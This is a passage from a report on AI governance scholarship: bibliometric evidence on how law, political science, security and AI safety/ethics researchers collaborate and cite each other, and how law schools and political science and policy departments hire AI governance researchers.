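These figures probably understate the overlap, because 43% of the records in the concepts set had no DOI and so could not match anything. Cheng and Schintler also did not check how many papers in each set were about AI in public administration, so some of the disagreement may be error by one of the systems. Still, measures of how often public administration scholars cite lawyers on AI could differ greatly between the two databases. Cheng and Schintler suggest that such classifications may also affect hiring and tenure for interdisciplinary scholars, but they don't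 test this.

### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is easier to interpret than a database's subject categories, because people who write a paper together have normally exchanged ideas. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) used co-authorship to examine whether technical AI papers with social aims still come from interdisciplinary teams.

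The study covered 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 in four sections of arXiv, a repository where computer scientists post their work. The researchers classified authors by their earlier publications. They assigned an author to one of three broad areas (computer science and engineering, natural science and medicine, or social science and humanities) if at least 90% of those publications were in that area, and gave all other authors two labels.

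Two research assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by whether they expressed an ethical or social concern, and one author settled disagreements. Markus and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. On test sentences, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that did express such a concern with the share of all sentences expressing one that it found.

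Mixed teams wrote more about society. In papers by teams with a social scientist or humanist but no natural scientist, an average of 20.9% of sentences were about society, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. But the share of all such sentences written by teams of computer scientists alone rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the mixed teams' share fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

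The share of papers written by computer scientists showed no significant trend, so it does not explain this change. Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences' demands for ethics statements may have worked, or that the field has moved from basic methods to applications. They also point out that some computational social scientists may count as computer scientists because of their education or career paths. If so, the decline in mixed teams would partly reflect how researchers were classified.

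This trend concerns technical papers, not governance scholarship in law reviews or political science journals, and "social" here includes work on medical imaging and hate-speech detection. It shows that a discipline can take up a subject without bringing in the people who already study it. This fits Jacobs's argument that disciplines overlap in their topics, but it is less encouraging for political scientists who hope that technical teams will need them.

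Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the division within computer science between AI safety and AI ethics research. Safety research covers problems such as keeping very capable systems under control, and ethics research covers problems such as bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers and authors by keywords, then linked authors who had written together.

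In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 most connected authors, so a fairly small group accounted for many of the links between communities. However, 51% of authors in the network had used keywords from both communities, which suggests that the two are not fully separate. The split cuts across disciplines. It is closer to the disagreement between Dafoe and Veale about what to govern, which also spans law and political science.

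### Work that the databases miss

Much governance research never appears in a journal. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes in its collection of AI safety papers work from organisations chosen by name, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the UK AI Security Institute. An institute can publish a report on its own website within weeks, which suits officials drafting rules. Unless the report later becomes an article, a search of Web of Science will probably miss it.

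Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they have not been reviewed and because the same work may appear again as a conference paper and be counted twice. This is reasonable for computer science, where conferences eventually publish much of the important work, but for governance it could exclude papers that have no other version. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Web of Science limited their coverage of preprints and of work in languages other than English.

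Gaps in the data make legal scholarship hard to count. The librarian Mikhail Koulikov checked eight general academic databases and found that their coverage of law reviews varied widely, even among databases that claimed to cover legal periodicals, according to an abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Law Review Rankings by Social Science Impact* (2010). *Measuring Bibliometric Coverage of German Law Journals* (2025) checked 51 journals against the databases Web of Science, OpenAlex and Scopus. It concludes that citation studies are rare in German legal scholarship more because of inadequate data than because lawyers are sceptical about counting. Student-edited American law reviews have also generally not assigned DOIs, so the matching method that Cheng and Schintler used would miss many of their articles.

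These gaps make AI governance research look smaller than it is, but it is unclear whether they make the fields look more or less divided. Institute reports often have authors from several fields, so leaving them out probably makes the fields look more separate. Law review articles may mostly cite other legal sources, and if so, leaving out these articles makes the fields look more connected.

### The missing citation study

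Nobody appears to have published a study of citations between legal, political science, security and policy research on AI. This is a serious gap, because such a study would be the most direct evidence of whether researchers in these fields read each other's work.

A few studies come close to measuring this division. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced references between AI research and other disciplines from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Because the study covers links between AI and other subjects, it can't show whether lawyers who write about AI read political scientists who do the same.

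*Fragmentation of AI research*, by the research-data company Digital Science, maps citations among research fields in general. Private law and commercial law do not appear on the map because less than 10% of their citations went to other fields. This suggests parts of law are unusually inward-looking, though lawyers who write about AI may not be typical of their field.

The rule-of-law study is a good model. Kantorowicz and González-Bustamante linked two journals or books whenever the same document cited both, then looked for groups with many links among their members. They found economics journals in one group, law reviews and other legal journals in another, and a mixed group of political science, law-and-society and empirical legal research connecting the two. AI governance research might have a similar structure, with policy scholars connecting the other fields, or it might have no connecting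 group.

Settling this would require a broader collection than any single database provides. Researchers would need to combine Web of Science and OpenAlex with a legal database and the publications of the main institutes, and merge different versions of the same paper. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* screened 93,684 records on AI, governance and statecraft by topic and examined the 1,370 strongest candidates. It also examined 500 records that its search terms would have excluded, which is a useful check on how much a search misses.

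The next step would be to assign each paper by its authors' departments and doctorates as well as by its journal, and report both results. A citation count would then have to allow for the size of each field. Let *s* be the share of law papers' citations within the collection that go to political science, and *p* be political science's share of the papers available to cite. The ratio

*R* = *s* / *p*

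equals 1 if lawyers cite political scientists as often as the size of the field would predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that political science makes up 20% of the papers and receives 5% of the lawyers' citations. Then *R* is 0.25, a quarter of the expected rate. The researchers should also calculate the ratio in the other direction, since political scientists may read lawyers more than lawyers read them. A 2014 study by Rick Vogel, which Cheng and Schintler cite, found this kind of imbalance between public administration and organisation studies. Knowledge moved mainly from the second to the first.

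Disciplines cite themselves more than others on almost every subject, so the study should compare a low ratio with the same ratio for an established topic such as climate policy. If the figures were similar, the divisions in AI governance would be ordinary for academic research. The ratios would describe links between whole fields, whereas an interdisciplinarity score measures how widely one researcher's work draws on distant fields.

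### Whether thin citation is a waste

If this study found that lawyers and security scholars rarely cited each other on AI, much of the separation could be harmless. A lawyer who asks whether the First Amendment limits the licensing of AI models needs court decisions and would gain little from a history of missile inspections. Some influence also leaves no citation. A lawyer might learn about chip tracking at a workshop, or cite a government report that drew on a security scholar's work without citing the scholar. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because they regard citations as an imperfect sign of whether ideas have reached someone.

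Separate work can be an advantage. If a lawyer and a policy analyst independently conclude that a compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, their agreement is better evidence than if one had taken the idea from the other.

Researchers waste effort when they spend months rediscovering what another field already knew, or build an argument on a claim that another field has good reason to reject. Citation counts can't identify these cases, because a missing citation looks the same whether or not the uncited paper would have changed the argument. Someone would have to read the work, for example by taking fifty law articles that propose licensing above a compute threshold and checking how many address objections that technical or policy researchers had already published. If most did, the lack of citations would have done little harm. If most relied on the threshold without noticing the objections,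 the division would be making the research worse, even if few of the researchers knew it.

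## How American law schools hire and where AI governance fits

American law schools hire new professors mainly through one national market, which opens in August and runs into the following spring. Candidates who study frontier AI go through the same steps as those who study tax, and usually have to offer to teach a subject already in the school's curriculum.

### From law degree to faculty vote

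Becoming a law professor starts with a law degree, preferably from a famous school. The Association of American Law Schools' *Highlights from the American Law School Faculty Study* (2024) reports that 71% of the 1,890 law professors who answered its 2023 survey had earned their JD at one of the most selective schools. Only 23% of those surveyed replied, so the exact figure is uncertain. Columbia Law School's *Do I want to be a law professor?* lists the other traditional credentials as excellent grades, work on a law review, and a prestigious clerkship (a job assisting a judge, usually for a year or two).

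Many graduates then practise law for a few years. Most future professors also take a pre-tenure fellowship, such as a visiting assistant professorship, which gives them time to write. Between 73% and 84% of each year's new hires from 2013 to 2022 had held one, as Erwin (2022) reports in a study of the market for environmental law professors. The share of new hires with a doctorate rose from 24% in 2011 to 2016 to 46% in 2017 to 2022.

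By this point the candidate needs a "job talk paper", a finished or nearly finished article in the style of a law review, where articles often exceed 20,000 words. The speakers in *Transcript for Academic Hiring Rituals*, a 2022 podcast by the Association for Political and Legal Anthropology, include anthropologists who found posts in law schools. One of them advises making the paper look as standard as possible, because the committee mainly wants evidence that the candidate can publish in highly ranked general law reviews.

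Candidates then join the Faculty Appointments Register, a searchable database that AALS runs for law schools. Registration cost $290 in 2024. Candidates list their education, publications and teaching preferences, and upload a CV, a research agenda and the job talk paper. AALS releases the profiles in two batches, in August and September, and hiring committees use the first most. Schools usually approach the candidates, the reverse of normal academic hiring.

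Schools start scheduling screening interviews within a week of the release, according to Leiter's *The new timetable of the law school hiring market* (2024). These interviews are now mostly by video and typically last 20 to 30 minutes. The strongest candidates are invited to visit the school after about a quarter of them, sometimes more. Some schools make offers as early as October, but others are still making them in February and March. Leiter has advised the University of Chicago's candidates since 2008, and he notes that this makes his sample unusual.

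During the visit the candidate meets small groups of professors, the dean and some students, and gives the job talk, whose length varies by school. A professor at Buffalo told APLA that candidates there speak for 30 to 35 minutes, while Chicago allowed 15. Questions follow, and at Buffalo the answers matter a great deal. The faculty then vote. Buffalo's professors vote twice, first on whether each finalist is good enough to appoint and then on how to rank them.

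### The pull of teaching needs

Leiter estimates that each year 80–85% of law schools hire to fill pressing teaching gaps. The rest do what law professors call "best athlete" hiring, looking for the most impressive scholar in any subject.

A teaching gap opens when, for example, the two people who teach property leave and the school needs someone else to teach it. University of Baltimore School of Law's *Assistant Professor Law* is unusually explicit about such needs. Baltimore sought teachers of torts, contracts, criminal law and other core subjects as part of a plan to prepare students for the NextGen bar exam, a new version of the test that graduates take to become lawyers. Passing the exam doesn't require any knowledge of frontier AI.

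Teaching needs matter most early in the hiring process. One professor told APLA that her committee began with more than 380 names from the register. The chair cut the list to about 170 candidates who might plausibly fit the three areas in which the school was hiring. The other members then scored only the remaining candidates' work, from one to five.

The Buffalo professor said that her colleagues pay most attention to publications when choosing among finalists, because they think people can learn to teach. An excellent article on AI governance could therefore win someone the job, but it may not get them past the first search of the register. They would also need to list torts, administrative law or another familiar course among their teaching preferences, and be able to teach it.

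Recent advertisements give some idea of how AI fits into these needs:

- Loyola University Chicago School of Law sought someone to teach torts, civil procedure, real estate and public-interest courses, among others.
- Syracuse University College of Law's *Associate Professor of Law* gives priority to civil procedure, alternative dispute resolution and contracts for two posts starting in 2027. Emerging technologies appear among the additional interests, beside environmental law, torts and evidence.
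- SMU Dedman School of Law's *Assistant Professor of Law* puts law and technology, including AI, on a level with civil procedure and with legislation and regulation.
- University of Arizona included AI among seven priorities, along with privacy, contracts and torts.
- UCLA School of Law (2026) invited candidates from all areas of law.

A specialist in AI liability who can teach torts could apply to all five schools. Someone who can teach only a seminar on frontier AI would have a realistic chance at perhaps two or three.

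Two other schools advertised posts defined by AI, both through university-wide programmes. University of Houston Law Center's *Assistant Professor* is part of a hiring campaign that the university's central leadership oversees, covering AI, health, energy and security. Indiana University's *Tenured/Tenure-Track Professor in Law and Emerging Technologies* (2026) is part of a plan to recruit 100 professors across the campus. These posts suggest that a law school is more willing to hire for AI when the university has set aside posts for subjects like it. They are valuable to AI governance researchers but may disappear when the programmes end. Seven advertisements are far too few to estimate how common either kind of post is.

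Candidates' advisers present them in much the same way. *Chicago Alumni and Fellows on the law teaching market, 2026-27* (Leiter, August 2026) advertised eleven candidates by the subjects they covered. It named 33 subjects, so the candidates averaged at least three each. AI appeared once, in brackets after "law & technology".

### The market in 2025–26

Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, has collected reports of new hires since 2006. Her list for 2025–26 contained 105 tenure-track hires at 75 schools as of 31 May 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)*. A later count, in University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report*, gives 108. Both counts are below the 2022–2025 average of 122 a year but well above the 2014–2021 average of 76. Lawsky recorded 167 hires in 2008, according to ABA Journal's *Fewer entry-level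 law profs hired for tenure-track jobs this year*.

The 75 schools made an average of 1.4 hires each. AALS has 194 member and fee-paying schools, so most law schools probably hired nobody at entry level.

The hiring year looked weaker even before it began. The first AALS bulletin of vacancies listed 118 entry-level, tenure-track posts, down from 143 a year earlier (Leiter, 2025, *18% decline in jobs in first AALS jobs bulletin*). The following April, Leiter (2026, *The collapse of the lateral market in law schools during 2025-26*) counted only about 50 new professors on Lawsky's list. He warned that the list was probably incomplete, and the number more than doubled over the next few weeks.

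Moves between schools, which law professors call lateral hiring, fell much further. Leiter's April list had about 30 moves, down from more than 100 the year before. Later additions raised the total to only half of the previous year's, Leiter wrote in *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26*. He assumed, without testing it, that the Trump administration's conflict with universities had made funding uncertain.

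A professor at the University of San Diego replied that annual comparisons mean little without a longer average, because each school hires irregularly. His school hired three professors from elsewhere in 2013, but only one to start in 2022 and one in 2025. One school's figures are therefore weak evidence of a trend, but many of these irregularities should cancel out across almost 200 schools. The drop by half is therefore probably real, although the previous year may have been unusually busy.

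The lateral market matters to AI governance because it lets professors move to posts that better fit their research. A professor might be hired to teach torts, publish on AI for several years, and then move to a school that wants an AI specialist. Indiana's post is open to such applicants. When schools stop recruiting from each other, more professors have to stay in the posts they were first hired for.

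### What environmental law suggests about a specialist market

The national figures combine many smaller markets, including environmental law. Erwin used Lawsky's records for 2011 to 2022 to compare new environmental law professors with other new hires. The environmental group consisted of the 62 people who listed environmental, natural resources or energy law as a specialty, excluding those hired to run legal clinics.

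| | Environmental law | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Law degree from one of 14 top-ranked schools | 60% | 75% |
| Additional degree | 79% | 58% |
| Clerkship | 44% | 57% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Fellowships were about as common as in the whole market, at 81%. All 62 had at least one fellowship, clerkship or other degree in addition to the law degree.

Erwin thinks environmental law is so interdisciplinary that specialists gain more from studying another field than from further general legal training. The specialists' additional degrees included ecology, genetics, anthropology and geography. AI governance may develop similarly, with a degree in computer science or international relations partly making up for a less famous law school. This is plausible but untested, and Erwin's comparison cannot show that the additional degrees got anyone hired.

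Environmental law accounted for about 5% of hires in an average year, and between 2014 and 2022 law schools usually hired three or four people a year in the field. If AI governance had taken the same share of the 105 hires in 2025–26, it would have filled five or six posts nationwide. That estimate may be too high, because environmental law has major statutes, decades of cases and courses that most schools already offer.

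Hiring in specialist fields can also grow quickly. Law schools hired nine environmental law professors in 2020 and eleven in 2022. Erwin suggests that the scholars who founded the field in the 1970s and 1980s may be retiring and that student demand may be stronger. AI governance has no founding generation about to retire, so almost all of its new posts would have to come from new demand.

Another problem with this count of specialists is that it may include people hired mainly to teach property. New hires can list up to four interests, and Erwin counted anyone who included an environmental subject. A similar count for AI would have the same weakness.

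### An AI safety scholar with a background in contracts

Yonathan Arbel, the first-named author of the 2024 law and AI safety agenda, teaches at the University of Alabama, where he leads an initiative on AI and law. The law school's *AI Legal Studies* highlights four of his works. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, written with Samuel Becher and published in 2022, covers the effects of software that can read contracts. A second covers AI and very small contracts, and a third, written with David Hoffman, covers AI and legal interpretation. Only the fourth, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, is mainly about how governments should regulate AI.

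The list suggests that Arbel came to AI through contract law. It can't establish what Alabama hired him to teach, and one career isn't enough to show a pattern. Still, his path is what one would expect in a hiring market organised around courses, since a professor who already teaches contracts can move gradually from studying contracts that AI reads to studying AI safety.

### What helps governance researchers and what keeps them out

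Law schools are unusually open to policy arguments. Law review articles often end by recommending what a court, agency or legislature should do, so an article on whether Congress should license frontier AI is normal legal scholarship. A political scientist who wrote the same article might have to explain what it contributed to a general theory.

Law reviews also suit a subject that changes quickly. Authors can submit an article to many of them at once, and the student editors often decide within weeks. Peer-reviewed journals usually require authors to submit to one journal at a time, and a decision can take many months. An AI governance researcher can therefore have an accepted article to show a hiring committee while the models it discusses are still in use. (Publication itself may take much longer.)

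One of APLA's speakers pointed out that candidates with a doctorate do not have to base the job talk on their dissertation. He suggested that an anthropologist could instead develop a single course paper on legal doctrine. Similarly, someone with a thesis on international AI agreements could present an article on whether an American agency has the power to enforce such an agreement.

Lacking a law degree is the most serious obstacle. SMU and Loyola both required a JD. Arizona's advertisement allowed "a J.D., Ph.D., or their equivalent", but the same speaker told APLA that such wording can be misleading, since a school may use it to consider applicants with foreign law degrees. In his experience, law schools very rarely hire someone with only a PhD. Even a security scholar who knew more than any lawyer about verifying AI agreements would normally have to spend three years earning a JD to compete.

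Law schools usually hire people with law degrees, but they once hired economists without them because interest in law and economics was growing faster than the supply of people trained in both. AI could produce a similar shortage. But more people now have both a law degree and a degree in another field, so a school that wants AI expertise may be able to find a lawyer who has it.

A second degree can count against a candidate. Another speaker remembered an interviewer who questioned her closely about a case from her clerkship and what she had advised the judge to do. She concluded that he saw her anthropology doctorate as almost a disadvantage and wanted to check that she could still reason like a lawyer. An AI governance researcher with a technical background can probably expect some of the same questions.

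Law schools have traditionally valued single-author articles, partly because a committee can then be sure who did the work, but reports on AI governance often have several authors. Three of the four works that Alabama highlights for Arbel have co-authors, so an established professor can clearly do joint work, but it is riskier for a candidate with only two or three publications.

Student editors may welcome a timely article on AI, but few can judge whether its claims about training runs or chip tracking are correct. Editors who are unsure may rely more on the author's reputation or law school, which would disadvantage newcomers.

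Reports for policymakers count for little in law school hiring. A researcher could spend three years at a governance institute, help to shape a bill, and still have no paper suitable for a job talk. Columbia advises candidates to have at least one polished piece of scholarship when they apply. A good report can be turned into a law review article, but adding the legal argument and footnotes takes months.

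A year or two in a fellowship can solve most of these problems for someone who already has a law degree. Some fellowships are now designed for this, including an AI risk governance post advertised as a Law Visiting Professorship. More articles and better advice would make little difference for people without a law degree.

### The candidates whom hiring counts leave out

Lawsky's list includes only people who were reported to have found posts, so it can't show how many AI governance researchers applied and failed. Five successful specialists could have come from six applicants or fifty, which would imply very different chances of being hired.

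The same problem affects comparisons between law schools. Leiter reports that Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia supply as much as half of the new professors in many years. But NYU sends many more candidates into the market than Chicago does, and he says that in most years a quarter or less of them find a post, compared with more than 80% of the Chicago alumni on the market in 2025–26.

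Around 2022, law schools made a little over one hire for every three candidates in the register. Leiter's *Advice for Academic Job Seekers* reports that the register's two batches that year contained 272 and 71 candidates. Law schools made about 122 hires a year in that period. The ratio is only an approximation, because some people find posts without using the register and others apply several years in a row. It also leaves out anyone who gave up before applying.

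*The Labor Market for New Law Professors* (George and Yoon, 2014) offers better evidence because it directly compares successful and unsuccessful candidates, using the 2007–08 hiring year. According to Erwin's summary, candidates were more likely to receive an offer if they had a degree from an elite law school, a recent graduation date, a well-placed article, a clerkship or a fellowship. These results date from long before anyone tried to build a legal career in AI governance.

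AALS already holds most of the information needed to study whether candidates who wrote about AI did better or worse than others with similar credentials. Researchers could match the profiles in its register with Lawsky's list. They would need to read the candidates' papers as well as their teaching preferences, because a well-advised AI governance researcher will probably have listed torts first.

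## How political science, security studies and policy schools hire

Political science departments advertise each post separately and wait for people to apply, whereas law schools search a central register. The wording of the advertisement therefore strongly influences who can compete. Security studies programmes and public policy schools use many of the same job boards as political science departments, but value experience outside universities more.

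### From doctorate to job talk

Political science departments expect a PhD, which usually takes at least five years. Doctoral students choose a subfield, learn its theories and methods, and write a dissertation they hope to publish as a book or a set of articles.

Advertisements peak in late summer and early autumn. Employers advertised 1,188 full-time American jobs on the national job board of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA) between July 2024 and June 2025, 45% of them between August and October (MPSA 2025). In August 2026, APSA also let each jobseeker send a brief message of interest to up to three employers before applying.

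Committees begin by removing applicants who do not match the advertisement. Carter, a former department chair, lists mismatched specialisms among the usual grounds in *Navigating the Academic Job Market Minefield*, along with unfinished degrees and missing documents. An AI governance researcher's chances at this stage vary a lot between posts. MIT advertised two posts in international relations for 2026 without naming any topic, so someone who studied AI treaties could apply for both. For a post starting in 2027, the University of Michigan wanted a scholar of either China or the Middle East and North Africa, so the same researcher might be ruled out unless their thesis on treaties covered China in enough depth.

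Publications matter most after that. In *PhD Students Should Think About Publishing From Day One*, Musgrave (2018) calls them the most important qualification he found, both as an applicant and as a committee member. They do not guarantee a job, but he thinks getting one is much harder without them. An invitation from a good journal to revise and resubmit an article can sometimes substitute for a publication.

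Blattman reports similar findings by Nate Jensen, who looked at political scientists' CVs and surveyed hiring committee members. Most candidates who made a department's longer shortlist of about a dozen people had published. Committee members disagreed about what else counted. Some emphasised fit with the department, others a sole-authored article in a top journal, and others recommendation letters or the reputation of the doctoral programme.

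The articles that impress these committees rarely recommend policies. Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney (2018) report in *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* that fewer than 9% of 7,792 peer-reviewed articles in the field contained an explicit policy recommendation, compared with 41% of articles in the magazines *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*. An AI governance researcher whose best paper proposes a rule has therefore written the kind of paper that political science journals seldom publish.

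Finalists visit the department and give a job talk, usually on part of the dissertation. The audience will want to know how the method rules out other explanations and which general theory the research improves. If the talk argues that American export controls slowed China's AI industry, someone will ask how the speaker knows that the industry would otherwise have grown faster, and someone else will ask what the case adds to theories of economic sanctions. A proposal for better export controls would answer neither question, though a law faculty might spend the whole hour discussing it.

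### Technology in the advertisements

Employers posting a job on the MPSA board choose a subfield and can then select up to two specialisms within it. In 2024–25, 33.5% of postings named no specialism. The counts below show how often employers selected some of the specialisms, and they include postdoctoral fellowships as well as professorships.

| Subfield | Specialism | Times selected |
|---|---|---|
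| International relations | International security | 61 |
| International relations | International political economy | 21 |
| International relations | Science and technology politics | 14 |
| Public policy | Environmental policy | 43 |
| Public policy | Science and technology policy | 36 |
| American politics | American political institutions | 47 |
| American politics | Politics and information technology | 4 |

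Employers selected one of the three technology specialisms in 54 postings, about 4.5% of the total. No posting is counted twice, because each belonged to only one subfield. This figure is not an estimate of jobs in AI governance, because the labels also cover subjects such as space, biotechnology and cyber security, and a department that wanted an AI specialist could have selected international security or no specialism.

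The figures suggest that a public policy posting is more likely to suit an AI governance researcher than one in international relations. Employers chose science and technology policy in about 22% of public policy postings, but science and technology politics in only 7% of international relations postings. Some of the public policy jobs were temporary, however. Postdoctoral openings in public policy rose from 22 to 54 in a year, and MPSA does not report how many of them were in technology.

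Fourteen postings in international relations may seem few, but many established specialisms had fewer. Within comparative politics, employers selected Russian politics six times and the politics of South Asia and India five times. Such low counts don't mean that political science has no place for experts on Russia. The comparison makes demand for AI governance look higher than it is, though, because the technology label also covers people who have never worked on AI, while the label for Russian politics fits experts on Russia exactly.

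APSA's figures are more recent but less detailed. APSA (2026) recorded 262 postings in the first half of 2026, of which 93 (35.5%) were tenure-track. This low share is normal because spring is the slow season for permanent posts. American politics had 62 postings, while international relations and "Other" had 33 each (12.6%).

### Governing AI and using it

A department that mentions AI in a job advertisement may want someone who studies how to govern the technology or someone who uses it to study other things. A scholar who trains a language model to sort parliamentary speeches by topic is a methodologist, and may have no opinion on whether governments should license that model. Three tenure-track advertisements show the range.

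Bowdoin, a liberal arts college in Maine, comes closest to advertising for an AI governance researcher. Its Department of Government and Legal Studies is hiring an assistant professor of comparative public policy or governance whose research involves the law or regulation of AI, or the use of AI in making policy. The job starts in July 2027 and includes taking turns teaching the introductory course in comparative politics or international relations. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings gave the college $50 million for AI work, which pays for ten new faculty positions, including this one.

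Penn State's *Assistant Professor, Political Science* position is open to scholars from any subfield who study AI and politics. The suggested topics include regulation, geopolitics, disinformation, election campaigns and new research methods that use AI. Whatever their topic, the professor must be able to teach political methodology, including causal inference (techniques for telling causes from coincidences), which may rule out someone who has spent years on treaty design.

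Indiana University's *Open Rank Professor of Political Science* (2026) is a post for a specialist in international relations who studies how "emerging computational technologies" affect conflict and security. The department gives priority to candidates trained in methods such as statistics, formal models or computer analysis of text. Research on military AI would clearly fit, but research on which agency should test commercial models probably would not, even though both are AI governance.

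Of these three departments, one placed the subject in comparative public policy, one in no particular subfield and one in international relations, so candidates have to search widely. The August 2026 issue of APSA's *Political Science Jobs* (2026) sorted 224 listings under twelve headings, none of which refers to technology. It had 45 in comparative politics, 28 in international relations, 24 under "Open", 20 in public policy and 18 under "Other". A post like Bowdoin's could reasonably appear under at least three of these headings, so the number of listings under any one of them would be a poor measure of demand for AI governance.

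Departments can also be open to AI governance researchers when they advertise for a broader subject. The University of Alabama is hiring an assistant professor of international relations who studies large changes in world politics, and lists technological innovation alongside migration, environmental change and new patterns of warfare. An AI specialist could apply, but would compete with specialists in all the other topics and would need to offer new theory or methods.

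### Whether the market is shrinking for everyone

If AI governance researchers struggle to find posts in political science, it may simply be because all applicants do. The two associations' figures partly support this.

| Postings | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPSA, all full-time, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | 1,086 | 1,188 | +9% |
| MPSA, tenure-track, same years | about 659 | 653 | −1% |
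| APSA, all, September–February, 2024–25 to 2025–26 | 582 | 503 | −14% |
| APSA, tenure-track, same months | 313 | 265 | −15% |
| APSA, all, January–June, 2025 to 2026 | 280 | 262 | −6% |
| APSA, tenure-track, same months | 97 | 93 | −4% |

The MPSA figures for 2023–24 come from MPSA (2024), and the APSA figures for September to February come from APSA (2026). Both of the later APSA periods include January and February 2026, so the two declines partly overlap.

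The MPSA job board grew in 2024–25, but all of the growth was in temporary and teaching posts. Advertisements for assistant professors fell from about 470 to 408. Departments advertised more posts open to several ranks, however, so the number that a new PhD could at least apply for hardly changed. Faculty postings in international relations stayed at 161. A board's total can also rise because more employers use it, and MPSA warns that its figures do not cover every job.

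The decline a year later looks more serious because it affected the autumn, when departments advertise most of their permanent posts. APSA says the market is still contracting and links the difficult climate to changes at the National Science Foundation and in federal rules on grants and visas. Departments had not obviously shrunk before then. APSA's *2024-25 Departmental Survey Research Brief Faculty and Salaries* (2026) gives an average of 18.5 faculty per department, almost the same as the year before. But departments can stop recruiting well before their size changes, because professors leave gradually.

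The market shrank, at least in 2025–26, but a general decline can't explain why one group does worse than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who studies Congress could apply for 40 posts in a normal year and an AI governance specialist could apply for 10. If every kind of post fell by 20%, they would have 32 and 8, and the person who studies Congress would still have four times as many openings.

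A shrinking job market would widen the gap if departments cut unusual posts first, and there is some sign of this. In APSA's *eJobs Data*, American and comparative politics gained listings in 2025–26 while "Other" lost them. A department that can fill only one of three vacancies will probably choose someone who can teach its required courses. However, Indiana and Bowdoin were both advertising AI-related posts for 2027 in the same weak market. Bowdoin's donated money would have protected its post from an ordinary budget cut, but most departments lack that protection.

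Like the law school figures, these counts leave out unsuccessful applicants. An AI specialist may have fewer openings to apply for but still have a better chance of getting a post if few other people are qualified.

### Regions, militaries and officials

University committees in security studies usually expect the doctorate and articles already described. Employers selected international security in almost a third of the international relations postings on the MPSA board, making it easily the most common specialism.

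The field is distinctive in demanding knowledge that people acquire slowly and partly outside a university, such as a foreign language, how a particular military works, or what officials actually worry about. Late in 2026, the *Job and Internship Openings* of the Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs (APSIA) included a research post at Harvard's Belfer Center on rivalry between the United States and China. Applicants needed a PhD, at least three years of related work, publications on technology or geopolitics, and professional fluency in Mandarin. The job includes supporting "Track 1.5" and "Track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. Government officials also attend the Track 1.5 meetings.

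Someone who had studied AI and also read Chinese military journals would be an excellent candidate for this post, but even very good work on AI alone would not qualify a candidate. This combination is more valuable in research on AI agreements than in most of AI governance, because the most important agreements would have to include China.

Nationality can matter too. Harvard would not sponsor a visa for the Belfer post. RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the American government, tells doctoral students applying for its summer programme that many defence projects require them to hold a security clearance or be eligible for one. This can exclude foreign researchers, even those who have published on the security of AI companies for years.

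Clearances also make an academic career harder, because scholars can't show classified work to hiring committees or outside reviewers. A researcher may learn more about military AI from two years of classified analysis than from anything in the open literature, but those years will look like a gap in publications.

### Economists, political scientists and practitioners

Public policy schools often employ former officials as well as professors from several disciplines. The *2025-2026 Faculty Guide* (2025) from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy lists 40 tenure-track professors and 29 other faculty. The school's previous guide, *Sanford Faculty Guide* (2024), includes Sarah Bermeo, an associate professor of public policy and political science, and Abdullah Antepli, a professor of the practice who works on faith-based diplomacy and whose highest listed degree is a master's.

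Schools usually hire professors of the practice for their professional experience, on contracts without tenure. The role might suit an AI governance researcher who has drafted legislation or run a government testing programme. But the MPSA job board listed only 24 such posts across all subjects in 2024–25, or 2% of the total.

Discipline still matters for tenure-track posts, even at schools willing to mix disciplines. Boston University's Pardee School of Global Studies encouraged people with policy experience to apply for a post in international economic policy, but required the successful candidate to be an economist. Under the tenure rules of a public policy department at American University, professors may base their research on the discipline they trained in, and are expected to publish it in respected peer-reviewed outlets suited to that discipline and subject. These rules favor an economist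 who publishes in economics journals, but it is less clear how they apply to someone whose subject has no obvious outlets.

The Volcker Alliance's *Tenure and Promotion at Schools of Public Affairs* provides the best evidence on how these schools judge people. It draws on interviews with 34 people at 33 schools. Twenty-five interviewees thought their school recognised different disciplines equally, and eight thought it favoured one. Most said economists are poorly equipped to judge a political scientist's methods or journals, so deans have to explain each field's customs to the others.

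This does not always work. One interviewee admitted that colleagues discuss research outside their own methods "like economists". Another had encouraged a young professor who had worked at the Treasury to publish in a public policy journal, but the professor feared that the economists wouldn't respect it. Two comments are especially relevant to AI governance. One person thought advancement was harder in emerging fields, and another had seen university authorities overturn a school's decisions, particularly in those fields.

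Schools with many disciplines also depend more on outside letters, because few colleagues know the candidate's subject well. Eleven interviewees described the letters as a possible veto, and two had seen a candidate rejected or colleagues change their minds because of a single critical letter. An AI governance researcher might need letters from a lawyer, a computer scientist and a political scientist, and a critical letter from any one of them could lead to rejection.

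### Whether policy work counts towards tenure

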